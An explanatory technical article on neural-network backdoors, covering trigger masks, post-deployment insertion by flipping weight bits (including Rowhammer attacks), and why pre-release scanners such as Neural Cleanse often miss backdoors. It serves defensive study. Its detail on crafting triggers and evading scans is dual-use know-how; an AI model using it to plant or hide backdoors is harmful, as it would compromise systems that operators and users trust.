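# Neural-network backdoors inserted after deployment: why pre-release scans miss them and what runtime detection must do

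## What are a backdoor and a pre-release scan?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a neural network. The network answers ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Many authors call this a trojan. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made the idea widely known by training image classifiers with backdoors. One of them classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, date an isolated precursor to 2013, but research on the subject grew quickly only after BadNets and two other papers from the same period.

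A pre-release scan tests a stored model for backdoors before deployment. The best-known public effort to build such scans is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's page describes the aim as detecting trojans "in a completed AI system", so that engineers can identify a bad model before deploying it. The scan examines one file at one moment, so it misses a post-deployment backdoor, which an attacker creates later by altering the running copy of the model.

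### Classifiers, weights and bits

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a traffic-sign classifier receives a small photograph, as a long row of numbers for the colours of the pixels, and returns one class, such as "stop", "give way" or "speed limit".

Between the photograph and the answer lie several layers of arithmetic. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer *i* computes

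a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the output of the layer before, w_i is a table of weights, b_i is a row of constants called biases, and φ is a simple non-linear function. A weight sets how strongly one number in a layer affects one number in the next. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the answers match the correct labels on a large set of examples. After that they stay fixed.

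The final layer has one output for each class, in this case each sign. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Each output has its own set of weights, so changing one set directly affects the score of one sign. A change in an early layer spreads through all the layers after it.

Computers store each weight as a short row of bits. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting stored weights, describes a common format with eight bits per weight. A program divides the weight by a scale factor, rounds the result to a whole number between −128 and 127, and stores that number. Seven of the bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The eighth, the sign bit, stands for −128.

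Suppose the scale factor is 0.005 and the weight is 0.025. The stored number is then 5, or 00000101 in binary. A bit flip changes one binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the lowest bit flips, 5 becomes 4 and the weight becomes 0.020, which hardly matters. If the sign bit flips, 5 becomes −123 and the weight becomes −0.615. In general, flipping the bit in position *j*, counting from zero at the lowest bit, changes the stored number by 2^j, and flipping the sign bit moves the weight by half its range.

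Bits also flip without an attacker. Rahaman and colleagues list low operating voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes. Most accidental flips do little harm. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which 100 random flips lowered a network's accuracy by less than 1%. A deliberate change differs because the attacker chooses where to make it.

### The two conditions

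Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an ordinary input, *y* for its correct class and *t* for the target class, which is the answer the attacker wants. The classifier has a backdoor if

- f(x) = y on ordinary inputs, and
- f(x with trigger) = t, whatever *x* shows.

In the traffic-sign example, let the trigger be a yellow square sticker and the target class "speed limit". A plain stop sign gets the answer "stop". The same sign with the sticker gets "speed limit", and so does a give-way sign with the sticker. (Two arrays of numbers, a mask and a pattern, state exactly which pixels the sticker replaces and with what.)

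*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) states the first condition more strictly. It requires the backdoored model to agree with the original clean model on every input without the trigger, even where the clean model is wrong. A defender who compared the two models on ordinary photographs would then find no difference. Real backdoors fall somewhat short of both conditions, so researchers report each as a rate.

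In some backdoors, the second condition holds only for inputs of certain classes. Gao and colleagues call these class-specific, and use class-agnostic for backdoors whose trigger works on inputs of any class. The sticker example is class-agnostic, as are most of the attacks and defences in their review. The stop-sign attack in BadNets is class-specific because it applied only to stop signs.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, since otherwise the model would fail often enough to make users suspicious. An attacker could therefore use a yellow square at the foot of a sign, but not blue sky behind it, which is too common.

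Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an unmodified model gets them wrong. An attacker using adversarial examples usually has to compute a new alteration for each input. With a backdoor, the attacker changes the model itself and can choose a convenient trigger and reuse it. This gives the defender one advantage, because a test can in principle find the change to the model.

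### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 ordinary photographs of signs and the classifier gets 950 right, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The tester sets aside the 100 photographs that show speed-limit signs, because those would count as successes even without the sticker, and adds the sticker to the other 900. The classifier answers "speed limit" for 873 of them, so the attack success rate is 97%.

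Suppose that a version of the same classifier without the backdoor gets 952 of the 1,000 photographs right, two more than the backdoored one. Two clean training runs can easily differ by that much, so the 95% figure alone gives no reason for suspicion. A buyer who does not know the trigger also cannot measure how the classifier performs on photographs that contain it.

In the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks were about as accurate on clean images as the network without a backdoor, which averaged 90.0%. The network with a yellow-square trigger averaged 89.3%, but it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Another network, whose trigger was a picture of a flower, scored 90.2% on clean images.

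A larger test set helps very little. If one photograph in 100,000 shows something close to the sticker, a set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. Even then, the backdoor would add only one wrong answer to fifty ordinary errors. Trying random stickers is no better. A three-by-three-pixel patch, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, has about 10^65 possible forms. A near match may sometimes be enough, but the tester also has to guess the patch's size and position.

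### What a scan is given, and how to score it

A scan therefore needs a method other than counting errors on ordinary inputs. The analyst uses the stored model, and perhaps a small set of clean examples, to produce a verdict or score for the whole model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the IARPA programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) name two main families of method: statistical analysis of the weights, and trigger inversion, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the model.

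The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories. These organisations can see little or none of the training data, so they can inspect only the model.

Two rates measure how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. If a scan flags 90 of 100 backdoored models and 5 of 100 clean ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

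Those rates can mislead when backdoors are rare. Among 1,000 models of which 10 have a backdoor, the same scan would flag 9 bad models and about 50 good ones, so fewer than one flag in six would point to a real backdoor. A scan's rates are calculated over models, while the rates for input-level detection, which tests whether an incoming input carries a trigger, are calculated over individual photographs. A false-positive rate of 1% may be tolerable for a scan that an analyst runs once per model, but on a server that handles 100,000 photographs a day it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, therefore ask researchers who propose a defence to report the delay and the loss of clean accuracy it causes, alongside the two rates.

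### From training to serving

The table follows the traffic-sign classifier from its training to its daily use.

| Stage | What happens | How a backdoor can enter | Where a defence can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer fits the weights to labelled photographs | Poisoned photographs, tampered training code, a dishonest contractor, a backdoored starting model | Training data and training procedure |
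| Storage | The developer writes the weights to a file | Someone edits or replaces the file | Records of where the file came from |
| Scanning | An analyst tests the stored file | No usual route | The finished model (pre-release scan) |
| Release | The file goes to the people who will run it | Someone swaps the file, or a conversion tool adds hidden logic | Comparison with the scanned file |
| Loading | A server copies the weights into memory | Someone alters the running copy | The weights in memory (integrity check) |
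| Serving | The running copy answers requests | Someone alters the running copy | The weights in memory, and each incoming photograph |

Gao and colleagues count six points at which an attacker can insert a backdoor. Five come before deployment: poisoned code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, and collaborative learning, in which many parties train one model together. The sixth comes after deployment.

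A backdoor can also be in different parts of a model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that enter through the training data, the weights, or the structure of the network, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. Poisoned data acts through the weights that training produces. A backdoor made by flipping bits after deployment is also in the weights, but it leaves no trace in the training data or training records.

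*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences along the same timeline, according to what the defender has to work with. After training, the defender has a finished model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. At deployment, the defender has the model on its device and must resist or detect tampering with the weights, for instance by checking a signature. During use, the defender controls only the incoming inputs. A backdoor created by tampering with deployed weights falls under both the post-training and deployment stages, and an organisation that divides its work this way could easily fail to assign it to anyone.

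Official terminology has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning as an attack on training, and note that validation and testing usually take place before deployment. Abbasi and colleagues go further and treat changes to a model's parameters after training, including bit flips in hardware, as a separate route of attack that calls for integrity checks on both the hardware and the model file.

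The loading row differs from the rows above it in where the weights are physically held. The stored file is on a disk or in a repository, while the running copy is in the server's memory as the model answers requests. *RADAR*, by Li and colleagues, explains that a network's weights take up megabytes to gigabytes, so they stay in main memory and the processor fetches them into its small on-chip cache for each computation. An altered weight in main memory can therefore affect one answer after another until the server reloads the file or overwrites that part of memory. The file itself does not change, so a second scan of it would give the same result as the first. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker's program that shares a server with the model and changes bits of the loaded weights, and they conclude that such an attack "cannot be mitigated through offline inspection".

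## What is a trigger mask, and how does it switch a backdoor on?

The yellow sticker in the traffic-sign example covers certain pixels and gives them certain colours. Researchers record these two facts in separate arrays of numbers, each with the height and width of the photograph. The trigger mask *m* has an entry from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the trigger replaces that pixel. The trigger pattern *p* holds the colour values to put there. An ordinary input *x* then becomes the stamped input

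x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where the dot means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the mask is 0 at a pixel, the original value stays. If it is 1, the pattern's value takes its place, and anything in between gives a mixture.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used this formula in one of the first backdoor scans, and most later scans of the same type build on it. The *Neural Cleanse* mask has one entry per pixel, shared by red, green and blue. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each colour in each pixel its own entry, but the arithmetic is the same.

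### A four-pixel example

The table shows one mask and one pattern applied to two four-pixel greyscale images, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask m | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pattern p | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First image | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| First image, stamped | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Second image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
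| Second image, stamped | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

For pixel 3 of the first image, the sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. This pixel still differs between the two images, but by half as much as before. Pixel 4 is 0.9 in both images because the mask there is 1, so the pattern completely replaces the original value. The pattern's values at pixels 1 and 2 have no effect because the mask there is 0.

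The trigger mask describes a change to the input and is not part of the model. An attacker can make the change with software, or roughly reproduce it by putting a printed sticker in front of a camera. The backdoor consists of model weights that respond strongly to the changed input.

### Hard and partial masks

A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, so the pattern completely replaces the photograph where the mask is one and leaves the rest unchanged. A partial mask has values between zero and one. With 0.2 at every pixel, for example, the stamped photograph is 80% original and 20% pattern.

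In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried both kinds on face-recognition systems, with an attacker who could only add images to the training set. One trigger was a pair of glasses that replaced the pixels it covered. Another was a cartoon or random noise blended faintly over the whole photograph. They also combined the two methods by blending in the glasses at a blend ratio of 0.2, and found the result hard to see. With one pair of sunglasses, 57 added images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

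The choice of mask affects who can use the trigger. Anyone can put on glasses before walking up to a camera, but blending a cartoon into the whole picture requires access to the image file, as Chen and colleagues point out. Whole-image blends are therefore less of a threat than physical objects to a defender who controls the camera and its connection to the server.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) uses a mask only for where the pattern goes and a separate blending ratio for how strongly it shows. Multiplying the two gives the mask *m* in the formula above.

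### How large is a trigger?

A mask's size can be measured by adding up its entries. A hard mask for a 4 by 4 patch has sixteen entries of 1, so its size is 16.

The other common measure is the share of the image that the trigger covers. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), an early paper on inserting backdoors into deployed models, calculates this for a square patch by dividing the patch's area by the image's area. A 10 by 10 patch on a 32 by 32 image covers 100 of 1,024 pixels, or about 9.8%. On a 224 by 224 image, the same patch covers about 0.2%.

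The two measures can differ widely for partial masks. A mask of 0.2 over a whole 32 by 32 image has a sum of 204.8, about twice that of the 10 by 10 patch, but it covers about ten times as much of the image. Neither measure accounts for the pattern, so a bright patch and one that nearly matches its background have the same size.

### Why the weights and the input must both change

Gu and colleagues explain a backdoored network by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that only detects the trigger. A final layer merges their outputs and gives the attacker's answer whenever the second network detects the trigger. An attacker who cannot change the network's structure has to produce the same behaviour through the weights of a single network.

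Some simple algebra shows why an altered weight can have little effect until the trigger appears. The score for a class is a sum of products, each of them a weight times an internal value that earlier layers compute from the input. Take one such product, w·a. If the attacker changes the weight by Δw and the trigger changes the internal value by Δa, the product becomes

(w + Δw)·(a + Δa) = w·a + w·Δa + Δw·a + Δw·Δa

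- w·a is the clean model's result on the ordinary input.
- w·Δa is what the trigger adds if nobody has altered the model.
- Δw·a is what the altered weight adds if the input has no trigger.
- Δw·Δa appears only when the model and the input have both changed.

If w is 0.5, a is 0.2, Δw is 1 and Δa is 6, the clean model gives 0.1 on the ordinary input. The trigger alone raises this to 3.1, and the altered weight alone raises it to 0.3. Together they raise it to 9.3. If the correct class scores 5, the target class scores higher only in the last case.

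Yu and colleagues use a similar decomposition, for a whole row of internal values, to explain why backdoors often leave marks in the final layer's weights. When the altered weight is in an earlier layer, the effect doesn't separate as cleanly into four terms because of the non-linear steps that follow, but it still depends on the weight and the input together.

Measurements on backdoors inserted during training fit this account. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues examined the neurons (the units that produce the internal values) most closely tied to a backdoor in a traffic-sign model. The average output of these neurons was 42.86 on clean images and 304.05 on images with the trigger, about seven times as high. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) found that once the values tied to the trigger reach their characteristic level, the rest of the image hardly affects the answer.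 This is why the same sticker can work on both a stop sign and a give-way sign.

### Testing the trigger and the altered weight separately

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured each part separately in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness that lets one program disturb bits in nearby memory. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the model's weights and structure, had a small set of ordinary images, and could run a program on the same machine. The attack changed one bit of one weight. George Mason University (2025), where the team works, describes the trigger as a uniform patch that works whatever the original image shows.

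The table gives the share of images assigned to the target class on four standard image sets. The third column gives the share that a classifier without a backdoor would put in an average class.

| Image set | Classes | Expected without a backdoor | Trigger alone | Altered weight alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 10% | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | about 2.3% | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% |
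| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 1% | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% |

The third column is needed because Li and colleagues count every test image, including those that belong to the target class, which the traffic-sign calculation in the previous section left out. On CIFAR-10, then, the altered weight alone had almost no effect, and the trigger alone moved about four images in a hundred into the target class.

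These figures are averages over many pairs of weight and trigger. On ImageNet, the trigger-alone figure has a spread of 2.22 percentage points around an average of 0.65, so a few triggers must have affected the clean model much more than the average trigger did.

A fixed alteration of an image can still fool a clean model. Li and colleagues also tried universal adversarial perturbations, which are single alterations designed to push many different images into one class of an unmodified model. These succeeded between 28.54% and 56.28% of the time, far more often than the backdoor triggers did without the bit flip, but well short of the triggers' success rate with it.

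*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports the same contrast with a different kind of change to the model. A trigger succeeded 1.29% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier and 100% of the time after edits to its weights.

For a defender, this rules out two simple tests. The first is to run ordinary photographs through the altered model, but in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment the bit flip lowered clean accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, or one photograph in 10,000. The second is to run a suspicious photograph through the stored file. An investigator who did this after an incident would probably get the correct answer and might dismiss the photograph as harmless. The photograph has to be tested on the running copy as well. If the two copies repeatedly give different answers to the same photograph, something about the running system has changed.

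### Trigger size against success

A larger trigger generally works better but is easier to notice. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues measured the success rates of different trigger sizes on a CIFAR-10 classifier, keeping the number of altered weights close to 145. A trigger covering 6.25% of the image (8 by 8 pixels) succeeded 89.40% of the time, and one covering 11.82% (11 by 11 pixels) succeeded 95.97% of the time. Two intermediate sizes had success rates between these.

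Clean accuracy changed even more, falling from about 91.9% before the attack to 77.24% with the smallest trigger and 90.56% with the largest. A person is least likely to spot the smallest trigger, but an ordinary accuracy test would easily catch the loss of nearly 15 points that came with it in this experiment. The same test might miss the largest trigger's loss of just over one point.

The figures come from one network and one target class, and they are now mainly of historical interest because Li and colleagues' later attack had a higher success rate and almost no loss of accuracy. A defender therefore cannot count on small triggers damaging the model. The broader trade-off between visibility and strength is better supported. Chen and colleagues found that success rose with the blend ratio, and Li and colleagues found that fainter triggers produced a weaker response inside the model.

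### The same mask, seen from the scanner's side

A trigger-inversion scan uses the same formula but starts with only the model and some clean images. It searches for a small mask *m* and a pattern *p* that together make the model classify images from all other classes as one class. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, the attacker's patch had size 16, and the *Neural Cleanse* search returned a mask of size 14.71.

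The search can succeed only if the model already responds to such a mask. Before the bit flip in Li and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's own trigger would not have counted as one, because it produced the target class in only 14.26% of cases on CIFAR-10.

### Triggers that a mask describes poorly

In the formula, each stamped pixel depends on its original value and two fixed numbers. Many possible triggers work differently.

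A warp is the clearest case of a trigger that a mask can't describe. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight, smooth distortion of the whole photograph, which moves existing pixels and adds no new content. Shifting the first four-pixel image above one place to the right, and repeating the edge pixel, changes its second pixel from 0.8 to 0.2. The same shift changes the second pixel of the other image from 0.1 to 0.9. No single mask entry between 0 and 1 can produce both changes, whatever the fixed pattern value. People also find warps hard to see. In the paper's inspection test, warped images fooled people 38.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 8.7% for images with four other kinds of trigger.

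The formula covers only some changes to the whole image. Halving the brightness fits, with a mask of 0.5 everywhere and a black pattern. But on a 32 by 32 image that mask has size 512, so a search for small masks would miss it. A filter that stretches the contrast would need negative mask entries, and one that mixes the colours does not fit at all. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that scans that assume a fixed input pattern fail to detect models whose trigger is a change of image style.

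In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues extend the formula to cover such cases:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

Here φ converts the photograph into another representation, the mask and pattern act there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the photograph unchanged, the formula is the original one. Other choices of φ cover filters, warps and changes to the numerical precision of the pixels. The disadvantage is that a scanner has to find φ as well as *m* and *p*.

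*InverTune* (2025), which describes a defence for models that link images with text, holds by contrast that the plain formula can reconstruct even global transformations. The two positions are partly compatible, because a recovered mask only has to produce the same wrong answer and need not look like the attacker's trigger. In Nguyen and Tran's experiments, for example, some networks had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself, and *Neural Cleanse* exposed those networks. Whether a mask can reveal a warp backdoor therefore depends on what the network learned to respond to.

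Other triggers use a different pattern for each input, so there is no fixed *p* to find. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that these triggers require more from the attacker, such as control of the training algorithm, and calls fixed patterns more realistic.

A text trigger consists of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Each token is either present or absent, so the trigger can't be blended into the input the way pixels can. Inserting it also moves everything after it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) deals with triggers of this kind and cites an earlier attack that changed only the rows of weights representing the trigger's tokens, with success rates between 93.5% and 98.3%. A language model looks up those rows only when the tokens occur in its input, so the change has no effect on text without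 them.

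## What do scans before release look for, and how often do they find it?

An analyst who scans a stored model knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Most scans therefore look for a side effect of the backdoor that makes one class measurably different from the rest. *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 scan whose mask formula appeared in the previous section, measures the smallest input change that makes the model predict each class. Other scans measure the model's internal values, its response to noise, or its weights.

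Pre-release scans have a mixed record. In a 2026 comparison of seven scanners for image models, none found two thirds of the backdoors without also flagging more than half of the clean models.

### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

If the traffic-sign classifier has no backdoor, a single patch that makes it label every photograph "speed limit" will probably have to be large, because it must outweigh the evidence for "stop", "give way" and every other sign. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, a patch the size of the sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut. The smallest patch that works for the target class cannot be larger than the attacker's trigger, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps the trigger small.

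The scan takes each class in turn and treats it as a possible target class *t*. It searches for the mask *m* and pattern *p* that minimise

L(f(x'), t) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here x' is the image stamped with the mask and pattern, and L is an error score that is low when the model answers *t*. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries, and λ sets how heavily size counts.

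With λ = 0.01, a mask of size 60 with an error of 0.05 scores 0.05 + 0.01 × 60 = 0.65. A mask of size 15 with the same error scores 0.20. A mask of size 5 that hardly ever produces the class has an error of 2 and scores 2.05. Of these three, the search picks the mask of size 15, which has the lowest score because it is small and still produces the class.

In practice the program adjusts one mask and one pattern step by step instead of comparing a list of candidates. It calculates how a slight change to each entry would affect the total, moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed. This method needs quantities that can change gradually, which is one reason the mask's entries can take any value between 0 and 1, even though the early attacks used only masks of 0s and 1s. Wang and colleagues also adjust λ during the search so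 that the mask still sends more than 99% of the clean images to the class.

For a classifier with 43 signs, the scan produces 43 masks. The amount of change needed depends on the images and the network, so the size of a single mask means little on its own, and the scan has to compare the masks with one another.

### The outlier test

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the search returns masks of sizes 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 68 and 15. The test then has four steps.

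1. Find the median size, which is 62.5.
2. Find how far each size lies from the median. The median of these ten distances is 2.5.
3. Multiply 2.5 by 1.4826, which gives about 3.7. The constant puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. Divide each class's distance by 3.7. The class with the mask of 15 scores 47.5 / 3.7, or about 12.8.

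Wang and colleagues call this score the anomaly index. They flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In the example, the next highest index is about 1.5, for the mask of 68, so the test flags only the class with the mask of 15. If that mask had been 59, the median and the spread would have stayed the same and no class would have had an index above 1.5.

Medians matter here because an extreme value hardly moves them. If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead, the mask of 15 would lower the mean to 58.2 and raise the standard deviation to 14.7, which would reduce its score to 2.9.

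In this example, the test would miss a backdoor whose smallest working mask has size 56, because the cut-off is 62.5 − 2 × 3.7, or about 55. If the sizes of the other masks varied more, the cut-off would be lower. The test can also miss backdoors when one model contains several. If five of the ten masks had size 15 and the others ranged from 63 to 68, the median would be 39, the scaled spread would be about 36, and every class would score below 1.

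### What Neural Cleanse found in its own tests

Wang and colleagues tested the scan on six backdoored models and their clean versions. They trained four of the backdoored models themselves, on images with a white square in one corner. The other two came from an earlier attack that ties the trigger to particular neurons. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

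| Backdoored model | Classes | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered mask | Clean classes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 1 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0 |

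In the last two models, the recovered mask still triggered the backdoor, though it was far smaller than the attacker's trigger and lay in a different part of the image.

The 23 mistaken flags in the YouTube Face model are partly due to its number of classes. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 29 of the model's 1,283 classes. Mask sizes don't follow that distribution exactly, since the clean version of the same model had no flagged classes. Still, a threshold that works for a model with ten classes may be too low for one with a thousand.

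Wang and colleagues then looked for conditions under which their scan breaks down.

Trigger size was one limit on the scan. In the traffic-sign model, square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, produced masks no smaller than those of the clean classes, so the scan missed them. The largest trigger it could detect depended on the task, ranging from 18% of the image in the digit model to 39% in the YouTube Face model.

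They also gave the traffic-sign model several backdoors, each with its own target class. When more than eight of the 43 classes were targets, the outlier test became unreliable, as in the example with five small masks. The search still recovered every trigger, so an analyst who inspected the masks could have noticed them.

When nine triggers all led to the same class, one run of the scan found only one of them. After three rounds of scanning and repair, every trigger's success rate was below 5%. So repairing a model after a single positive scan may leave other triggers working.

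Detecting a class-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on some kinds of input, requires a separate search for every pair of original class and target class. A model that recognizes 43 signs would need 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor this way in the digit model, which has only 90 pairs.

Scans were slow even without the pairs. One search on the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds on a single graphics processor, so searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. A full scan of the 2,622-class models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the first few steps of each search usually showed which classes were worth pursuing. They stopped most searches early and completed only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours. The index of the target class barely changed,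 from 3.91 to 3.92.

### Other side effects a scan can measure

A small mask is a good sign of a patch and a poor sign of a warp or a filter. One response is to run the search on internal values instead of pixels. Near the end of the network, a photograph has become a row of a few hundred or thousand numbers, its features. Yu and colleagues write the features of a photograph with a trigger as

f(x̂) = f(x) + δ

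where f(x) now stands for the features of the ordinary photograph, and δ is the shift that the trigger causes. A sticker and a warp look nothing alike in pixels, but either can cause a consistent shift in the features. FeatureRE, the feature-space scanner from the 2022 work on style triggers, searches for such a shift. It works best when the shift clearly separates photographs with the trigger from ordinary ones, and some attackers train their models to keep the two groups close together.

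Both kinds of inversion need clean images, which the recipient of a model may not have. Several scanners use random noise instead. MM-BD (2024) adjusts noise to maximize the margin by which one class's score exceeds all the others. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if one class's margin is unusually large. The reasoning is that a backdoor lets the target class reach scores that ordinary features would not produce. FreeEagle (2023) is similar but feeds artificial internal values into the later half of the network. BARBIE (2025) also works on the later layers and measures how strongly the classes compete there.

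Another approach is to train a detector, a classifier that learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones using many known examples of both. The analyst doesn't need a theory of what a backdoor looks like, but does need to train hundreds of example models. A detector trained on patch backdoors in one type of network may also fail on other triggers and other networks.

The cheapest scans run no inputs at all and only compute statistics of the weights. DQ, by Fields and colleagues, averages the final-layer weights of each class and flags a model in which one average is too high. Yu and colleagues explain why this can work. When a developer trains a model on a poisoned photograph, each training step changes the target class's final-layer weights by an amount proportional to

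(1 − p)·f(x̂)

where p, here, is the probability that the model currently gives to the target class. Early in training p might be 0.1, so the factor is 0.9 and the weights rise quickly. Once p reaches 0.99 the factor is 0.01 and they almost stop. Thousands of such steps can leave the target class with visibly larger weights than the other classes.

A backdoor does not always make the target class's average weight stand out. In one network that Yu and colleagues examined, training on a blended trigger raised the class's bias, the constant added to its score, and left its average weight unremarkable. In other networks only some of the weights shifted, and averaging hides such a change. DQ found every backdoor in GoogLeNet networks on two image sets but failed on several other network types.

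### Seven scanners on the same models

Developers usually test a scanner on models they choose themselves, so published detection rates are hard to compare. Yu and colleagues ran seven earlier scanners on the same collection of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. The collection covers four image sets, twelve network types and ten ways of inserting a backdoor during training.

| Scanner | What it measures | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
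|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Smallest mask for each class | 45.33% | 13.81% | 4 minutes to over 24 hours |
| FeatureRE | Shift in the features | 43.67% | 12.86% | 3.7 hours |
| DF-TND | Ease of pushing inputs into each class | 22.42% | 10.48% | 2.8 hours |
| FreeEagle | Scores from artificial internal values | 37.92% | 12.38% | 10 minutes |
| MM-BD | Largest margin reached from noise | 38.67% | 21.43% | 8 minutes |
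| BARBIE | Competition between classes in later layers | 87.85% | 59.05% | 1.7 hours |
| DQ | Average final-layer weight | 64.08% | 11.43% | 0.23 milliseconds |

The reported detection rate of 45.33% for Neural Cleanse is probably too low. Yu and colleagues also give its detection rate on each image set, and those rates correspond to 700 of the 1,200 backdoored models, or 58.3%. The same check on the false alarms gives 29 of 210, which matches the 13.81% in the table. At 58.3%, Neural Cleanse would rank third, behind BARBIE and DQ.

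Neural Cleanse's results depend heavily on the type of trigger. On the digit models, where all the backdoors used patch triggers, it found every backdoor and raised no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, where most of the backdoors used other kinds of trigger, it found 52.78% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 18.18% of the clean models. An analyst who knew that the trigger was a small patch could rely on the scan much more than these averages suggest, but analysts seldom know this in advance.

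BARBIE finds the most backdoors but is among the least useful scanners here, because it also flags more than half of the clean models. Yu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the clean models, which they trained from scratch with different random starting points, disrupted its decision rule. If one model in ten has a backdoor, a flag from BARBIE raises the probability that a model has one from 10% to only 14%, whereas a flag from DQ raises it to 38%.

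A clean result is also weak evidence. Under the same assumption, a model that passes Neural Cleanse still has a 6.6% chance of containing a backdoor, or 5.1% with the corrected detection rate. These figures cover only backdoors that were in the file when the analyst scanned it.

Yu and colleagues trained a further 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to configure the scanners in this comparison. They found that the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse, DQ and MM-BD were no longer the best choice when the network type or image set changed, so they chose the threshold that maximised each scanner's performance for each combination. Most analysts could not set thresholds this well, because someone who has downloaded a single model rarely has a matching collection of clean and backdoored ones. The rates would probably have been worse with the published thresholds.

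Three of the slower scanners, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND, got further help on the traffic signs and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They examined only the presumed target class, because searching every class would have taken too long. Yu and colleagues report that this made a negligible difference to accuracy. The times in the table are for searching all classes. For Neural Cleanse, using graphics processors, they are 3.8 minutes on the digits, 6.4 minutes on CIFAR-10, 73 minutes on the traffic signs and more than a day on TinyImageNet.

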